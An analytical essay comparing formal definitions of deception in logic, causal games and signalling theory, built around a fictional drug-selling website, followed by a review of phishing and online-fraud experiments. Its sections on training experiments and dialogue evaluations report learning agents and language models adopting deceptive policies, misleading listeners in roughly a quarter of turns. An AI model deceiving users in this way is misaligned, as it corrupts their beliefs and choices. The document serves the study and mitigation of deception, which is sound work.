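Bonnet and colleagues describe persuasion as an intentional action, but their formula requires only that the persuader know what belief will result. Suppose an honest pharmacy's website begins its description of a drug with the word "non-opioid", because some customers cannot tolerate opioids. The next line warns that the drug can still cause dependency. The pharmacy knows that John reads only first lines and will conclude that the drug is not addictive. It doesn't want him to believe this, but it still satisfies `Deceives` because it knowingly causes a belief that it takes to be false.

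Most people would say that John has misunderstood the pharmacy and that it has not deceived him. Adding Sakama and colleagues' intention condition, `I_i B_j φ`, gives this result. In their logic, a speaker intends everything that follows logically from what she intends, but not necessarily every effect she foresees.

Bonnet and colleagues could reply that intention is hard to establish in a program. An investigator can find out whether a database listed the drug as addictive and whether the program predicted how John would read the page, but it is less clear what would show that the program intended him to misread it. The pharmacy could also be criticized for not putting the warning in the first line, though that seems to be a complaint about carelessness.

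Van Ditmarsch's formal definition also leaves out intention, but it still excludes the pharmacy case because it counts only announcements that the speaker believes to be false, and the pharmacy believes that its drug is non-opioid. The 2021 formula requires neither an intention nor a statement, and either requirement would have excluded the case.

### Targets who do not choose rationally

The formula for influence relies on the conditional `[j rstit] φ`, which is true whenever j is not rational. Suppose John believes the bot and considers the drug his only hope of a good outcome, but never takes a pill out of inertia. The formula can still be true, because it requires only that every *rational* choice lead to the drug. The bot would then count as having successfully influenced John to take the drug, even though he never took it.

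The simplest repair is to add `X Rat_j`, the condition that John will in fact choose rationally. Lorini and Sartor can express the same condition in their logic, which has a formula meaning that an agent's current choice is rational.

In their proofs, Bonnet and colleagues close the gap by assuming that the bot *knows* that John will be rational. In their model, whatever an agent knows independently of its own choice is true in every history through the present moment, so John is rational in every such history. After the message, taking the drug is his only rational choice, so there is no history in which he leaves it in the closet. The assumption therefore removes the freedom to do otherwise that Lorini and Sartor had tried to preserve, a consequence that Bonnet and colleagues don't discuss.

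The definition of influence doesn't need the assumption, because it concerns only what John does if he is rational. One can instead assume that John will be rational and that the bot *believes* this. The bot's beliefs depend only on histories it finds plausible, so John can still have an irrational option. He then takes the drug as the bot expected, although he could have chosen not to.

Bonnet and colleagues would probably defend their choice by saying that they limit the paper to rational agents because they are mainly interested in artificial ones. They plan to include emotions and richer notions of rationality in later work. However, the target in their own example is human, a man with back pain.

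### Harm that would have come anyway

A malevolent deceiver satisfies `B_i X(B_j φ → bad_j)`. Like the conditional about rationality, this one can be true for the wrong reason. Suppose a customer is already addicted to the website's drug and has incurable pain, and the site believes things will go badly for him whatever anyone does. The site tells him his parcel will arrive on Tuesday, knowing it will arrive on Thursday. Since the site believes `X bad_j` in any case, it also believes the conditional, so its lie about the delivery date counts as malevolent deception. The same lie would count as benevolent if the site expected the customer's life to go well.

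Bonnet and colleagues' examples don't have this problem. The gambler who thinks he is certain to win loses money *because* he thinks so, and they presumably meant the arrow to express such a connection. Sakama and colleagues' `⇒` would express it directly, as in `B_i X(B_j φ ⇒ bad_j)`.

A repair within the 2021 language is to require also that the deceiver believe

`◇X(¬B_j φ ∧ ¬bad_j)`

This means that in at least one possible history the target neither believes φ nor comes to harm. John's case meets this condition, because the bot could have stayed silent and John could have skipped the drug. The addicted customer's case correctly does not. But if a doctor might still cure him, there is a history in which the site doesn't lie about the parcel and the doctor cures him. The lie then counts as malevolent again, although it doesn't affect whether he is cured. A full solution has to compare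 histories that differ only in the belief and its effects.

### True statements

A website writes, "In our two-week trial, no patient became dependent." This is true, because dependency on this drug takes two months to develop. The site knows that John will conclude that the drug is not addictive.

Bonnet and colleagues say that they don't explicitly model such cases, and that persuasion simply captures telling the truth. That is correct if φ is what the site wrote, since the site believes that its sentence about the trial is true. But φ can also be the conclusion John draws. The site knowingly makes him believe that the drug is not addictive, which the site believes is false, so `Deceives` is true. The formula therefore covers more cases than they claim, but it doesn't distinguish a misleading truth from a lie, because it doesn't represent the words used.

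Heidenreich gives a formula by Sakama and colleagues that does record them. It dates from 2010, when they presented it as a definition of deception, and Sakama later used it for half-truths. With m for the true statement and p for the false conclusion, it reads:

`C_ij m ∧ B_i m ∧ I_i B_j m ∧ B_i B_j((m ∧ ¬B_j ¬p) → p) ∧ B_i ¬B_j ¬p ∧ B_i ¬p ∧ I_i B_j p`

The speaker tells the hearer m, believes it, and wants the hearer to believe it too. He thinks the hearer will infer p from m unless the hearer already believes p is false, and that the hearer has no such belief. He believes p is false but intends the hearer to believe it. The formula doesn't require the hearer to come to believe p, so it describes an attempt to deceive. Adding `C_ij m ∧ B_i m` to the 2021 formula would combine the true statement with a belief that the hearer actually forms.

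Sakama and colleagues rank half-truths as less bad than lies, because the speaker says only what he believes. John would have little reason to care about the difference, since he ends up with the same false belief and the same pills.

People who measure deception must also decide whether misleading truths count. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an evaluation of how AI agents influence one another, has a category for false assertions, such as an invented approval or a claim that the source documents contradict. The category excludes "leaving things out, or quoting true facts selectively". This makes answers easier to check against documents, but the two-week trial would pass as honest.

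### What other logics add and leave out

The table compares the conditions in six definitions. "Result" means what has to happen to the target.

| Definition | Belief about the claim | Intention or knowledge | Statement needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorini and Sartor, influence | None | None | No | Every rational choice has the effect, and the target could have avoided it |
| Bonnet and colleagues, influence | None | Knows the effect | No | Every rational choice has the effect |
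| Bonnet and colleagues, deception | Believes it false | Knows the effect | No | Belief |
| Sakama and colleagues, lie | Believes it false | Intends the belief | Yes | None |
| Sakama and colleagues, deception by lying | Believes it false | Intends the belief | Yes | The lie causes the belief |
| Van Ditmarsch, lie | Believes it false | Neither | Yes | Depends on the type of hearer |

The two definitions of influence also differ in whether the influencer's action must make a difference. Lorini and Sartor require the target to have an alternative, which rules out the case of Ann's empty closet, but they don't require the influencer's action to change what the target does. A message to a customer who was going to buy anyway can therefore count as influence. Lorini and Sartor exclude this case from a separate notion, *strong influence*, and Bonnet and colleagues build that extra condition into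 their basic definition.

Heidenreich assessed earlier formal definitions of deception against five conditions drawn from the philosophical literature. The deceiver must believe the claim is false, direct the deception at someone, intend to deceive, provide evidence, and succeed. A definition should also not require a statement. None of the definitions he reviewed fully met this standard. The 2021 formula appeared after his review, and by his standard it lacks the intention condition. It also has no explicit evidence condition, but the model partly makes up for this because its agents change their beliefs only by learning what has happened and drawing conclusions. Nobody in the model can plant a belief by operating on someone's brain.

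In the 2021 model, every agent learns what every other agent did, which also makes forged evidence hard to represent. Suppose a site can post either a genuine review or a forged one. If these are two different actions, John learns which one the site performed. A modeller therefore has to treat them as a single action, "post a review", and represent the dishonesty in the site's beliefs. Van Ditmarsch's logic handles this better. Truthful, lying and bluffing announcements are different actions in it, but a credulous hearer mistakes a lie for a truthful announcement.

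Van Ditmarsch's three kinds of announcement don't overlap, because a speaker believes a claim, believes its opposite, or believes neither. Sakama and colleagues likewise prove that a statement meant to convince the hearer must be sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit, and can be only one of these. In the 2021 logic, deceiving and smooth-talking can overlap, but defining smooth-talking by what the seller believes rather than what he knows would separate them.

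### Later logics and automatic checking

A website can also invent the person who vouches for its drug. The 2021 logic has a fixed list of agents, so a modeller can't easily describe John as believing in a Dr Weber who doesn't exist. *Changing agents and ascribing beliefs in dynamic epistemic logic* (2022) addresses this kind of case with a children's story in which a mouse scares off a fox by announcing a gruffalo that likes to eat foxes. The fox comes to believe that the gruffalo exists and has beliefs. An owl who missed the conversation doesn't believe this until the mouse deceives it in the same way. A website could likewise show each visitor a different invented doctor. *Beyond the Spell* (2024) applies dynamic logic to another form of deception, misdirection.

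Other work has tried to make logics of influence easier for computers to use. Models in standard STIT logic are typically infinite, so a program can't in practice search one to check whether a formula is true in it. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that* (Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin, 2022) replaces these models with finite lists of what each agent controls and what each is trying to change. An agent can also control whether another agent controls something. The memory needed to check a formula in such a model grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

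Herzig and colleagues use this to restate Lorini and Sartor's definition of influence. In their example, one agent controls the heating and another controls the window. The second agent prefers the window closed when the heating is on and otherwise doesn't care. The first agent switches the heating on and so influences the second to close the window. A program can verify this by checking the possible attempts.

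The same logic could represent Ann taking away John's control over whether he ingests the drug, much as Ulysses gives up his own control when he has himself tied to the mast. Like Lorini and Sartor's original definition, it would not classify this as influence. The logic cannot represent the bot's deception because its language has no operator for belief.

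## Deception in causal models and in games

Under the logical formulas, a message is deception only if the persuader knows that it will work, so a website that convinces three visitors in a hundred deceives none of them. Causal models and game theory handle this case better because they use probabilities. They also help explain why John should believe any seller when he presumably knows that some lie, which his story leaves out.

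### The website as a causal game

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) proposes a definition of deception meant to apply also to programs that learn from experience. It represents a situation as a *structural causal game*, a diagram with three kinds of variables. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables describe what the agents do, and utility variables measure how well things go for each agent. Solid arrows show which variables depend on which, and dotted arrows show what an agent observes before deciding. Each agent chooses a *policy*, a rule for what to do given what it observes, to maximize its expected utility.

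The only chance variable in John's case is whether the drug is safe or addictive. The bot observes this and decides whether to claim that the drug is safe or disclose that it isn't. John observes only the bot's message and decides whether to buy. The bot's utility depends on whether John buys, and John's also depends on whether the drug is safe.

In such a game, one agent deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

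- the deceiver intends to bring about the target's decision
- the target believes the claim, and the claim is false
- the deceiver does not believe the claim

Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice and then decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if it is not attacked and 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

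A weak signaller that retreats reveals that it is weak, so it gets only 1 point. If it defends as a strong one would, the target doesn't attack and the signaller gets 2. The signaller therefore always defends, and the target never attacks a defender, since nine defenders in ten are strong. Neither can do better by changing its policy alone, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*. Whenever the signaller is weak, it deceives the target about its strength.

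### Reading belief off behaviour

Whether programs have beliefs is controversial, so Ward and colleagues define belief by what an agent does. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. By this definition, John believes the drug is safe when he buys it. He would also have bought it if he had seen proof that it was safe, and he would have declined if he had seen proof that it was addictive.

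The bot fails the test because it claims the drug is safe whether or not it is. A script that never checked the product data would fail for the same reason, so a seller who doesn't care whether his claim is true can be a deceiver here, as under Carson's variant of the traditional definition. The test gives a stranger result for a salesman who sincerely thinks the drug is safe but would say so even if he knew otherwise. His claim doesn't depend on the facts either, so by this test he doesn't believe it.

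An agent intends an outcome if the outcome was its reason for acting, meaning it would have acted differently had the outcome been certain anyway. Suppose a bot lies to a customer, John. If the bot had even a small reason not to lie, such as the risk of a fine, it would have told the truth had John been certain to buy. It therefore lied to make him buy.

This condition gives a better answer than the logical formulas do in the case of the honest pharmacy, which begins its page with "non-opioid" and foresees that John will misread it. The pharmacy wrote that line for customers who cannot tolerate opioids, so it would have written the same page even if John's purchase had been certain. It therefore did not deceive him.

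Ward and colleagues use two other examples to show that mistakes are not deception. In one, a submarine honestly reports a minefield's location to another submarine, but noise garbles the message and the receiver gets the wrong location. The sender wanted the receiver to steer correctly, so it did not intend the decision the receiver made. In the other, a tennis umpire whose observations are 99% accurate wrongly calls a ball in. The umpire believes the call, as the honest salesman believes his claim about the drug.

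Defining belief by behaviour also has drawbacks. The visitor with the expired bank card can't buy anything, so learning the truth about the drug would not change what he does. By this definition, he has no belief about its safety, and the seller hasn't deceived him. The definition therefore can't separate belief success from choice success in his case. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions, and that a yes-or-no notion of belief is less precise than a graded one.

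Taken literally, the second condition also doesn't require the deceiver to have caused the false belief. Suppose John already believes that all modern painkillers are harmless, and a website that says nothing about safety uses a discount to persuade him to buy some. The website intends the purchase, John has a false belief, and the website doesn't share it, so the three conditions count this as deception.

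An earlier definition doesn't refer to belief or intention. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an *incentive* to deceive by comparing the game with one in which the target can observe the truth. A website has this incentive if it gains from influencing John's purchase, would have no such influence if he could observe whether the drug was safe, and leaves him acting differently than he would in that case. The definition covers lies, omissions, and a seller who doesn't know whether his drug is safe but stops John from finding out. It also implies that nobody can have an incentive to deceive John about something he observes for himself.

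### Training programs that could deceive

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested whether simple learning programs would deceive and how to stop them. They trained a signaller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out policies and keeps those that earn more reward. The target followed a fixed policy that was its best reply in equilibrium.

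One of the two games was the war game. In the other, the signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a signal to the target, which has to guess the number. The signaller usually gains when the target guesses correctly, but one time in ten it gains more if the target guesses the next number up (or 0 if the number is 2). The target's best policy is still to trust the signal, because the signal is right nine times in ten.

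Without any safeguard, the signaller learned the deceptive policy in both games. Sahbane and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first trains the signaller as if its actions could not affect what the target does. In the war game this produced honest behaviour, because a signaller that cannot affect the attack has no reason to do anything other than what suits its type. In the guessing game the signaller learned nothing, because it could earn reward only by influencing the target. A sales bot trained this way would have no reason to lie to John or to inform him.

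The second remedy, *shielding*, checks each improved policy against the definition of deception and rejects those that deceive. It found the best honest policy in both games. However, it had to start from a policy known to be safe, and it checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games. Sahbane and colleagues say the best policies in both games are easy to work out without training, so their results are a proof of concept and not evidence about how often real systems deceive.

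### How many sites can lie

In both games, misleading the target benefits the signaller only one time in ten, so the target does well to trust the signaller. John's decision about whether to trust a website depends on a similar calculation.

Suppose that 60% of websites sell a safe drug worth +10 to John, and the rest sell an addictive one worth −30. Declining is worth 0. If John has no other information, buying has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so he declines.

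Now let the sites send messages. All the safe sites say that their drug is safe. A share `d` of the bad sites lie by saying the same, and the others disclose that their drug is addictive. If John knows these proportions, Bayes' rule tells him how likely a drug is to be safe when a site says so:

`P(safe | claim) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4d)`

If `d` is 0.3, then out of 100 sites, 60 claim safety truthfully, 12 lie and 28 disclose. A site claiming safety is telling the truth with probability 0.6 / 0.72, or about 0.83. Buying from a site that claims safety has an expected value of about +3.3, so John buys. If he buys from one of the 12 lying sites, that site has deceived him.

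Buying is worthwhile when the probability that the drug is safe is above 0.75, because the loss from a bad drug is three times the gain from a safe one. That probability falls to 0.75 when `d` reaches 0.5. If `d` is any higher, the claim no longer persuades him.

| Share of bad sites that lie | Probability of safety after the claim | Expected value of buying | John's choice | Average value per visit |
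|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +10 | Buys | +6 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | +3.3 | Buys | +2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | Either | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | −1.4 | Declines | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −6 | Declines | 0 |

So lies work only while enough claims are true, which in this market means at least three in four. The honest sellers' claims give John a reason to believe anyone. Once too many sellers lie, the honest ones lose their customers too.

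The last column shows that John can benefit from listening even when he knows that some sites will deceive him. With `d` at 0.3, he gains 2.4 per visit on average, compared with 0 if he ignored all messages. But every lie still reduces his average gain, which would be 6 per visit if all sites were honest.

The table also shows a weakness in the behavioural test of belief. When `d` is 0.6, John thinks there is a 71% chance that the drug is safe, but he declines because the possible loss is so large. He acts exactly as he would if he had observed that the drug was addictive, so by the test he believes it is addictive, when he is only being careful.

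### Why some bad sellers tell the truth

It isn't obvious why `d` would stay at 0.3. If sellers lose nothing by lying and John buys from every site that claims safety, all the bad sellers will lie. Then `d` rises to 1 and John stops buying.

One explanation is that liars face a penalty, such as a fine, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a model in which the penalty grows with the size of the lie and is multiplied by a number `k`, which sets how heavily lying is penalized in general. If `k` is 0, messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that sending them carries no penalty. In John's market, `d` could stay at 0.3 if only 30% of the bad sellers are willing to lie for the profit from a sale.

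If all bad sellers instead face the same expected fine for lying, and it is lower than the profit from a sale, there is only one equilibrium. Half of them lie, which leaves John indifferent between buying and not buying, and he buys from only some of the sites that claim safety. If the expected fine is 40% of the profit, he buys from those sites 40% of the time, because all bad sellers would lie if he bought more often and none would if he bought less often. Raising the expected fine to 60% of the profit makes John buy 60% of the time, but half of the bad sellers still lie. Once the expected fine exceeds the profit, no bad seller lies.

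John can also look for his own evidence. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) models a deceiver who reports a quantity, such as a position, and whose penalty grows the further his report is from the truth. The receiver is *undeceivable* over a range of values if each true value leads to a different report, because she can then work back from an exaggerated report to the truth. If every website added ten points to its drug's score for pain relief, John could subtract ten. The receiver is *deceivable* over a range if every value in it leads to the same report, because she then learns only that the truth is somewhere in the range. In that case, she can investigate and obtain imperfect evidence about which part of the range the truth is in.

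Suppose that every bad site lies, but John can consult an independent tester who flags 80% of addictive drugs and 10% of safe ones. If the tester doesn't flag a drug, the probability that it is safe is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), about 0.87, and John buys. The honest sites get most of their customers back. But since every site makes the same claim, John buys because the tester didn't flag the drug, not because of what the site says. A fifth of the lying sites still make a sale because the tester misses their drugs.

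All of this assumes that John knows `d` and applies Bayes' rule. A credulous John who buys from every site that claims safety would lose an average of 6 per visit if all the bad sites lied. John could also rely on an outdated estimate. If he thinks `d` is still 0.3 when it has risen to 0.8, he keeps buying and loses an average of 3.9 per purchase. Many lies can therefore succeed in a market while buyers are slow to learn how common lying has become.

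Buyers may notice that something is wrong without understanding how sellers are misleading them. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) considers agents who can't model their opponents' reasoning, though their opponents can model theirs. The weaker agent compares its opponent's behaviour with what it expected and switches to a defensive policy if the two don't match. For example, it might quit the game even though, given its beliefs, it should keep playing. In the two games tested, this led to fairer outcomes and less exploitation. John could do something similar by counting disclosures. If `d` were 0.3, about 28 sites in 100 would admit that their drug was addictive. If he finds only 8, he has reason to stop buying even if he can't tell which sites are lying.

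### Deceptive compared with what

In the market where `d` is 0.3, John correctly believes that a site claiming safety has an 83% chance of selling a safe drug. This is puzzling because, as *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* explains, the meaning of a signal in these games is just how it changes the receiver's probabilities. If someone says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the other time, a child could conclude that the word means "probably a dog, possibly a tree". By the same reasoning, "safe" would mean "83% likely to be safe", and the lying sites would be using the word correctly.

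In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), the economist Joel Sobel separates lying from deception. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning the sender knows to be false. The accepted meaning comes from ordinary language, so "safe" means safe however often sellers misuse the word. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth.

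More precisely, let `μ(m)` be the probabilities that the receiver assigns after message `m`. The message is deceptive if some other message `n` gives the true state a positive probability and

`μ(m) = p μ(n) + (1 − p) ρ`

where `p` is at least 0 and below 1, and `ρ` gives the true state no probability at all. The beliefs after `m` are then a mixture of the beliefs after `n` and something entirely wrong. On a lying site, `m` is the claim and `n` is disclosure, which would have made John certain that the drug was addictive. The claim leaves him only 17% confident of that, so `p` is 0.17 and the claim is deceptive. A safe site that makes the same claim isn't deceptive, even though it also leaves John uncertain, because disclosing a risk that doesn't exist would have misled him more.

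Telling part of the truth is deceptive whenever the sender could have told all of it, because the comparison is with the best available message. The definition therefore covers misleading truths. A lie that everybody expects and discounts isn't deceptive, nor is a message that the receiver ignores. Sobel also defines a message as *damaging* if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. When `d` is 0.6, the lying sites still deceive John about their drug but don't damage him, because he declines either way. Sobel says his definition of damage captures all the conditions in the Federal Trade Commission's test.

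In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms compares the receiver's beliefs before and after a signal. The signal carries misinformation if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state or raises it for a false one. It is deception if the sender sends such signals systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. When `d` is 0.3, the lying sites meet this definition because they raise John's probability of safety from 0.6 to 0.83 and gain a sale while he loses 30. If all the bad sites lie, the claim leaves his probability at 0.6 and carries no misinformation. For Sobel, it would still be deceptive if John would have believed a site that admitted the risk.

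Don Fallis and Peter Lewis have argued that Skyrms's analysis misclassifies some signals. Suppose John thinks a drug is equally likely to be safe, mildly addictive or strongly addictive, and it is in fact mildly addictive. A website tells him truthfully that it is not safe. The probabilities he assigns to the other two possibilities each rise from a third to a half. One of them is false, so Skyrms's analysis counts the message as misinformation, although John is better informed than before.

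Judging all of John's probabilities together would be more sensible. The Brier score, a common measure, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, so lower scores are better. His score falls from 0.67 to 0.5, so by this standard the message has not misled him. Sobel would still call the message deceptive if the website could have told him that the drug was mildly addictive.

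### Deception as regret

A different approach is to ask whether John would have been better off if he had never visited the website. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) measures deception by the listener's *regret*, which is the reward he would have expected from acting on his prior beliefs minus the reward he can expect after hearing the speaker. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the paper's explanation makes clear that positive regret means deception.) The paper calls a speaker altruistic if the regret is negative and neutral if it is zero.

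With `d` at 0.3, John's regret is 30 on a lying site, because he would otherwise have declined, and −10 on a safe site. A website that knows its drug is addictive but doesn't say so is neutral if John would have declined anyway.

The choice of benchmark matters more if John starts out optimistic. Suppose 80% of sites sell the safe drug. Buying without any information then has an expected value of +2, so he would buy. If all the bad sites claim their drug is safe, the claim doesn't change his probabilities or his choice, so his regret is zero. Yet a seller who knows the drug is addictive has lied to him and kept him from making a better choice. The definition misses lies that merely sustain a false belief, because it compares the outcome with what John would have done on his own.

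The definition can also count honest people as deceivers. *Formalizing Deception*, a forum post with a similar definition, gives the example of a police officer questioning a murder suspect. Under its definition, information is deceptive if an observer who knew everything and shared the officer's goal would prefer her to decide without it. An innocent suspect who truthfully admits that he was the last person seen with the victim may therefore be giving deceptive information. Similarly, if a safe site honestly mentions one badly done study that reported dependency, and the optimistic John decides not to buy, his regret is 10.

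Abdulhai and colleagues can avoid some of these results by making the reward the accuracy of the listener's beliefs instead of his practical success. Ann's lie about contaminated pills then counts as deceptive even though it does John good. They tested which reward matches people's judgments by asking 50 people to rate how deceptive speakers were when selling a house, giving nutrition advice and making small talk. For the house sale, the ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with regret about beliefs and 0.34 with regret about outcomes. The order was the same in the other two situations, but the correlations were weaker. A combination of both did best in all three, with a correlation of 0.70 for the house sale, but its weights came from a regression, which would tend to favour it. These results give some support to treating belief success as the core of deception.

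The table below applies the definitions to five cases. In the first, second and fourth cases, 60% of sites sell the safe drug, and in the third and fifth, 80% do. The third column assumes John would believe a site that disclosed the risk.

| Case | Ward and colleagues (2023) | Sobel: deceptive | Sobel: damaging | Skyrms | Regret about outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A site lies, 30% of bad sites do so, and John buys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
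| A site lies, 60% of bad sites do so, and John declines | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A site lies to an optimistic John, who would have bought anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A seller sincerely but wrongly says that the drug is safe, and John buys | No | No | No | Yes, if systematic | Yes |
| A safe site truthfully mentions a bad study, and an optimistic John declines | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

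Only the first case, which is closest to the original story, gets the same answer under every definition. The fourth case separates definitions that depend on what the seller knew or believed from those that depend only on effects. The last case is awkward for both Sobel's definition and the regret view. Sobel's formal definition doesn't include the sender's intentions, so it implies that a site that could have kept quiet about the study deceives John by telling him about it.

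### Measuring deception by language models

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to conversations between language models, the programs behind chatbots. They had one model try to persuade another in four tasks, such as getting a buyer to view a house. They described each situation as a list of true or false features, such as whether the house has a garage, and had a model estimate what the listener believed about each feature as the conversation went on.

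"Regret" has a different meaning in this paper. It measures how much the listener's beliefs change, whether towards the truth or away from it. The new measure, *belief misalignment*, is closer to the earlier regret about beliefs:

`(distance from the truth at the end − distance from the truth at the start) / number of the speaker's messages`

The distance is the sum of the listener's errors over all the features. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.61 with a count of false statements. The correlation with the size of the belief change alone was 0.74, even though that measure doesn't distinguish informing from misleading, so the raters may partly have been responding to how persuasive the speaker was.

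John's case shows a problem with adding up errors. Suppose he starts with a probability of 0.5 that the drug relieves pain and 0.5 that it causes no dependency. The bot raises both to 0.95. The first claim is true and the second is false. His total error was 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 before the message and is 0.05 + 0.95 = 1 after it, so the misalignment is zero. A seller could offset any lie by adding enough true statements. To avoid this, the measure would have to give more weight to the features that matter most to John's decision.

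Abdulhai and colleagues report that eight models were deceptive in about 26% of their turns without any instruction to deceive. The models included GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3.1, which are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems. Additional training to follow instructions did not reliably reduce deception. In the house task, the largest Llama model's misalignment score rose from 0.20 to 0.67 after this training, on a scale from 0 to 1. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that before this training, the model may have been too weak at the task to benefit from deception.

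Abdulhai and colleagues also used the measure as a penalty during training. A Llama model that learned to avoid misleading its listener over the whole conversation scored 0.11 in the house task, 77.6% lower than the 0.49 of the standard instruction-trained version. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53. They describe this as no significant sacrifice, and the scores varied widely between conversations, but the difference might matter to a company that earns money from house viewings.

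## How misleading websites change people's choices

Someone who buys a drug from a website that falsely calls it safe might have bought it anyway. To find out whether the claim caused the purchase, a researcher needs a second group of similar people who see the same website without the claim.

The measured effect of a lie also depends on what the second group reads instead. In the logical model, the optimistic John makes the same choice whether the website lies about the risk or doesn't mention it, but he chooses differently if it gives him accurate information. Comparing the lie with accurate information better measures what a visitor loses by being lied to.

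Few experiments have such a control group. Many measure only whether people believe a website, partly because researchers can't sell people dangerous drugs as part of an experiment. So there is more evidence about whether misleading websites change people's beliefs than about whether they change people's choices.

### Reaching the page

People often follow a link because they trust whoever seems to have sent it. *Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006) describes an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues on phishing, which means luring people to fraudulent websites, usually to get their passwords or card numbers. The researchers used information from the internet to work out which students at a university knew each other, then sent emails that appeared to come from friends. Of the people who got one, 72% responded, compared with 16% of those who got an email from an unknown address.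 Both emails were fraudulent, so the difference shows how much appearing to come from a friend increased the response rate. The experiment measured responses to an email, not beliefs or purchases.

Sellers of illegal medicines also use email. *Dirt Cheap and Without Prescription* (Ivanitskaya, Brookins-Fisher and colleagues, 2010) cites a study of health-related spam in which about half of the sellers had deactivated their links within a week and three-quarters within a month, so a page can disappear before its buyers have reason to complain.

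The order of products on a shopping site partly determines what visitors look at. *Product-related deceptive information practices in B2C e-commerce* reports two online experiments in which manipulated product details and the display order both influenced what people chose. A seller can therefore gain sales by getting a product moved up the list, even from shoppers who read no false information about it.

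### Judging whether the site is genuine

Dhamija and colleagues showed 22 university students and staff a series of websites and asked whether each was genuine. Of the 19 scored sites, 7 were real and 12 were fraudulent. Participants judged 11.6 correctly on average, compared with the 9.5 expected from tossing a coin. Averaged over the sites, they accepted 75% of the real ones and 47% of the fakes, so they could tell the difference to some extent.

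The most successful fake copied a bank's homepage and used an address with two v's in place of a w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants. Many mentioned its "cute" design and the amount of detail. Two mentioned an animated bear, and one of them thought it would take a lot of effort to copy. Another participant opened the Chinese version of the page, which was the bank's real page, and concluded that a fake could never be this good. Of the two who recognized the fake, one noticed the double v and the other noticed an outdated date.

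Participants became suspicious when an address had a string of numbers in place of a name. They were also better at spotting fakes that asked for a lot of personal data, which between 68% and 82% of participants identified. But they were suspicious of some honest sites too. For example, 77% called a stockbroker's real page a fake. The page was designed for mobile phones, had no graphics and used another company's address.

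The five people who looked only at the content of the pages, and never at the address bar, got the five lowest scores. Neither education nor hours of computer use correlated significantly with the scores, though a sample of 22 could have revealed only a strong correlation. The study measured only belief success. Dhamija and colleagues thought ordinary users would do worse, because they had told the participants to look for fakes. The instruction may also have made people more suspicious of the real sites.

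*Deceit and Deception*, a later and larger study of phishing, also measured belief by asking people to rate how authentic pages seemed. Pages with deceptive addresses could still get high ratings if the address fitted the content, and logos of outside organisations that appeared to endorse the site raised ratings further. Pages that overemphasised security seemed less authentic.

These studies concern websites that pretend to belong to somebody else, whereas John's website may really be the drug shop it claims to be, and he needs to know whether the shop is honest. *Perils of Internet fraud* (Grazioli and Jarvenpaa, 2000) is an early experiment on imitation sites. It compared how experienced internet shoppers evaluated a real commercial site and a forged copy, which had been changed to increase their trust and make buying seem less risky. The experiment also recorded whether they ordered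 a laptop, so it measured choices as well as beliefs. Most of the shoppers failed to detect the fraud.

In *Where did they go wrong?*, Grazioli (2004) had 80 business students visit either a real online shop or a copy with six deceptive changes. The students had to help a friend decide whether to buy a $625 laptop there, according to *Phishing and Pharming and Phraud, oh my*, a Human Factors International newsletter article about the experiment. The changes included a forged seal from a consumer organisation, an offer of a full refund with no time limit, and a claim to have sold 25,000 machines. Of the students who saw the altered shop, 55% trusted it, 30% were suspicious and 15% were unsure. Of those who saw the real shop, only 38% trusted it, 32% were suspicious and 30% were unsure.

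With about forty people in each group, chance could easily explain the gap between 55% and 38%. But the figures for suspicion are almost the same, which suggests that the students' doubts had little to do with whether the shop was lying. The real shop was at a disadvantage, because an honest seller can't make up its sales figures or offer a refund it can't afford.

The students who judged correctly concentrated on what they could check with somebody outside the shop, such as the seal, the warranty and the address. The altered shop gave an address in Seattle but a Californian telephone code. Those who missed the deception relied more on customers' testimonials, for which they had only the shop's word. This does not prove that checking made the difference, since people who check may also be more careful in other ways.

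Grazioli and Wang found in *Looking Without Seeing* that less experienced shoppers seem to notice clues that a site may be deceptive but fail to evaluate and combine them correctly. For example, a shopper might see the wrong telephone code without suspecting the site.

### Believing a claim that one cannot check

John could call the company or look up its address, but he can't find out before he buys the drug whether it will make him dependent. He can only compare the claim with what he already knows.

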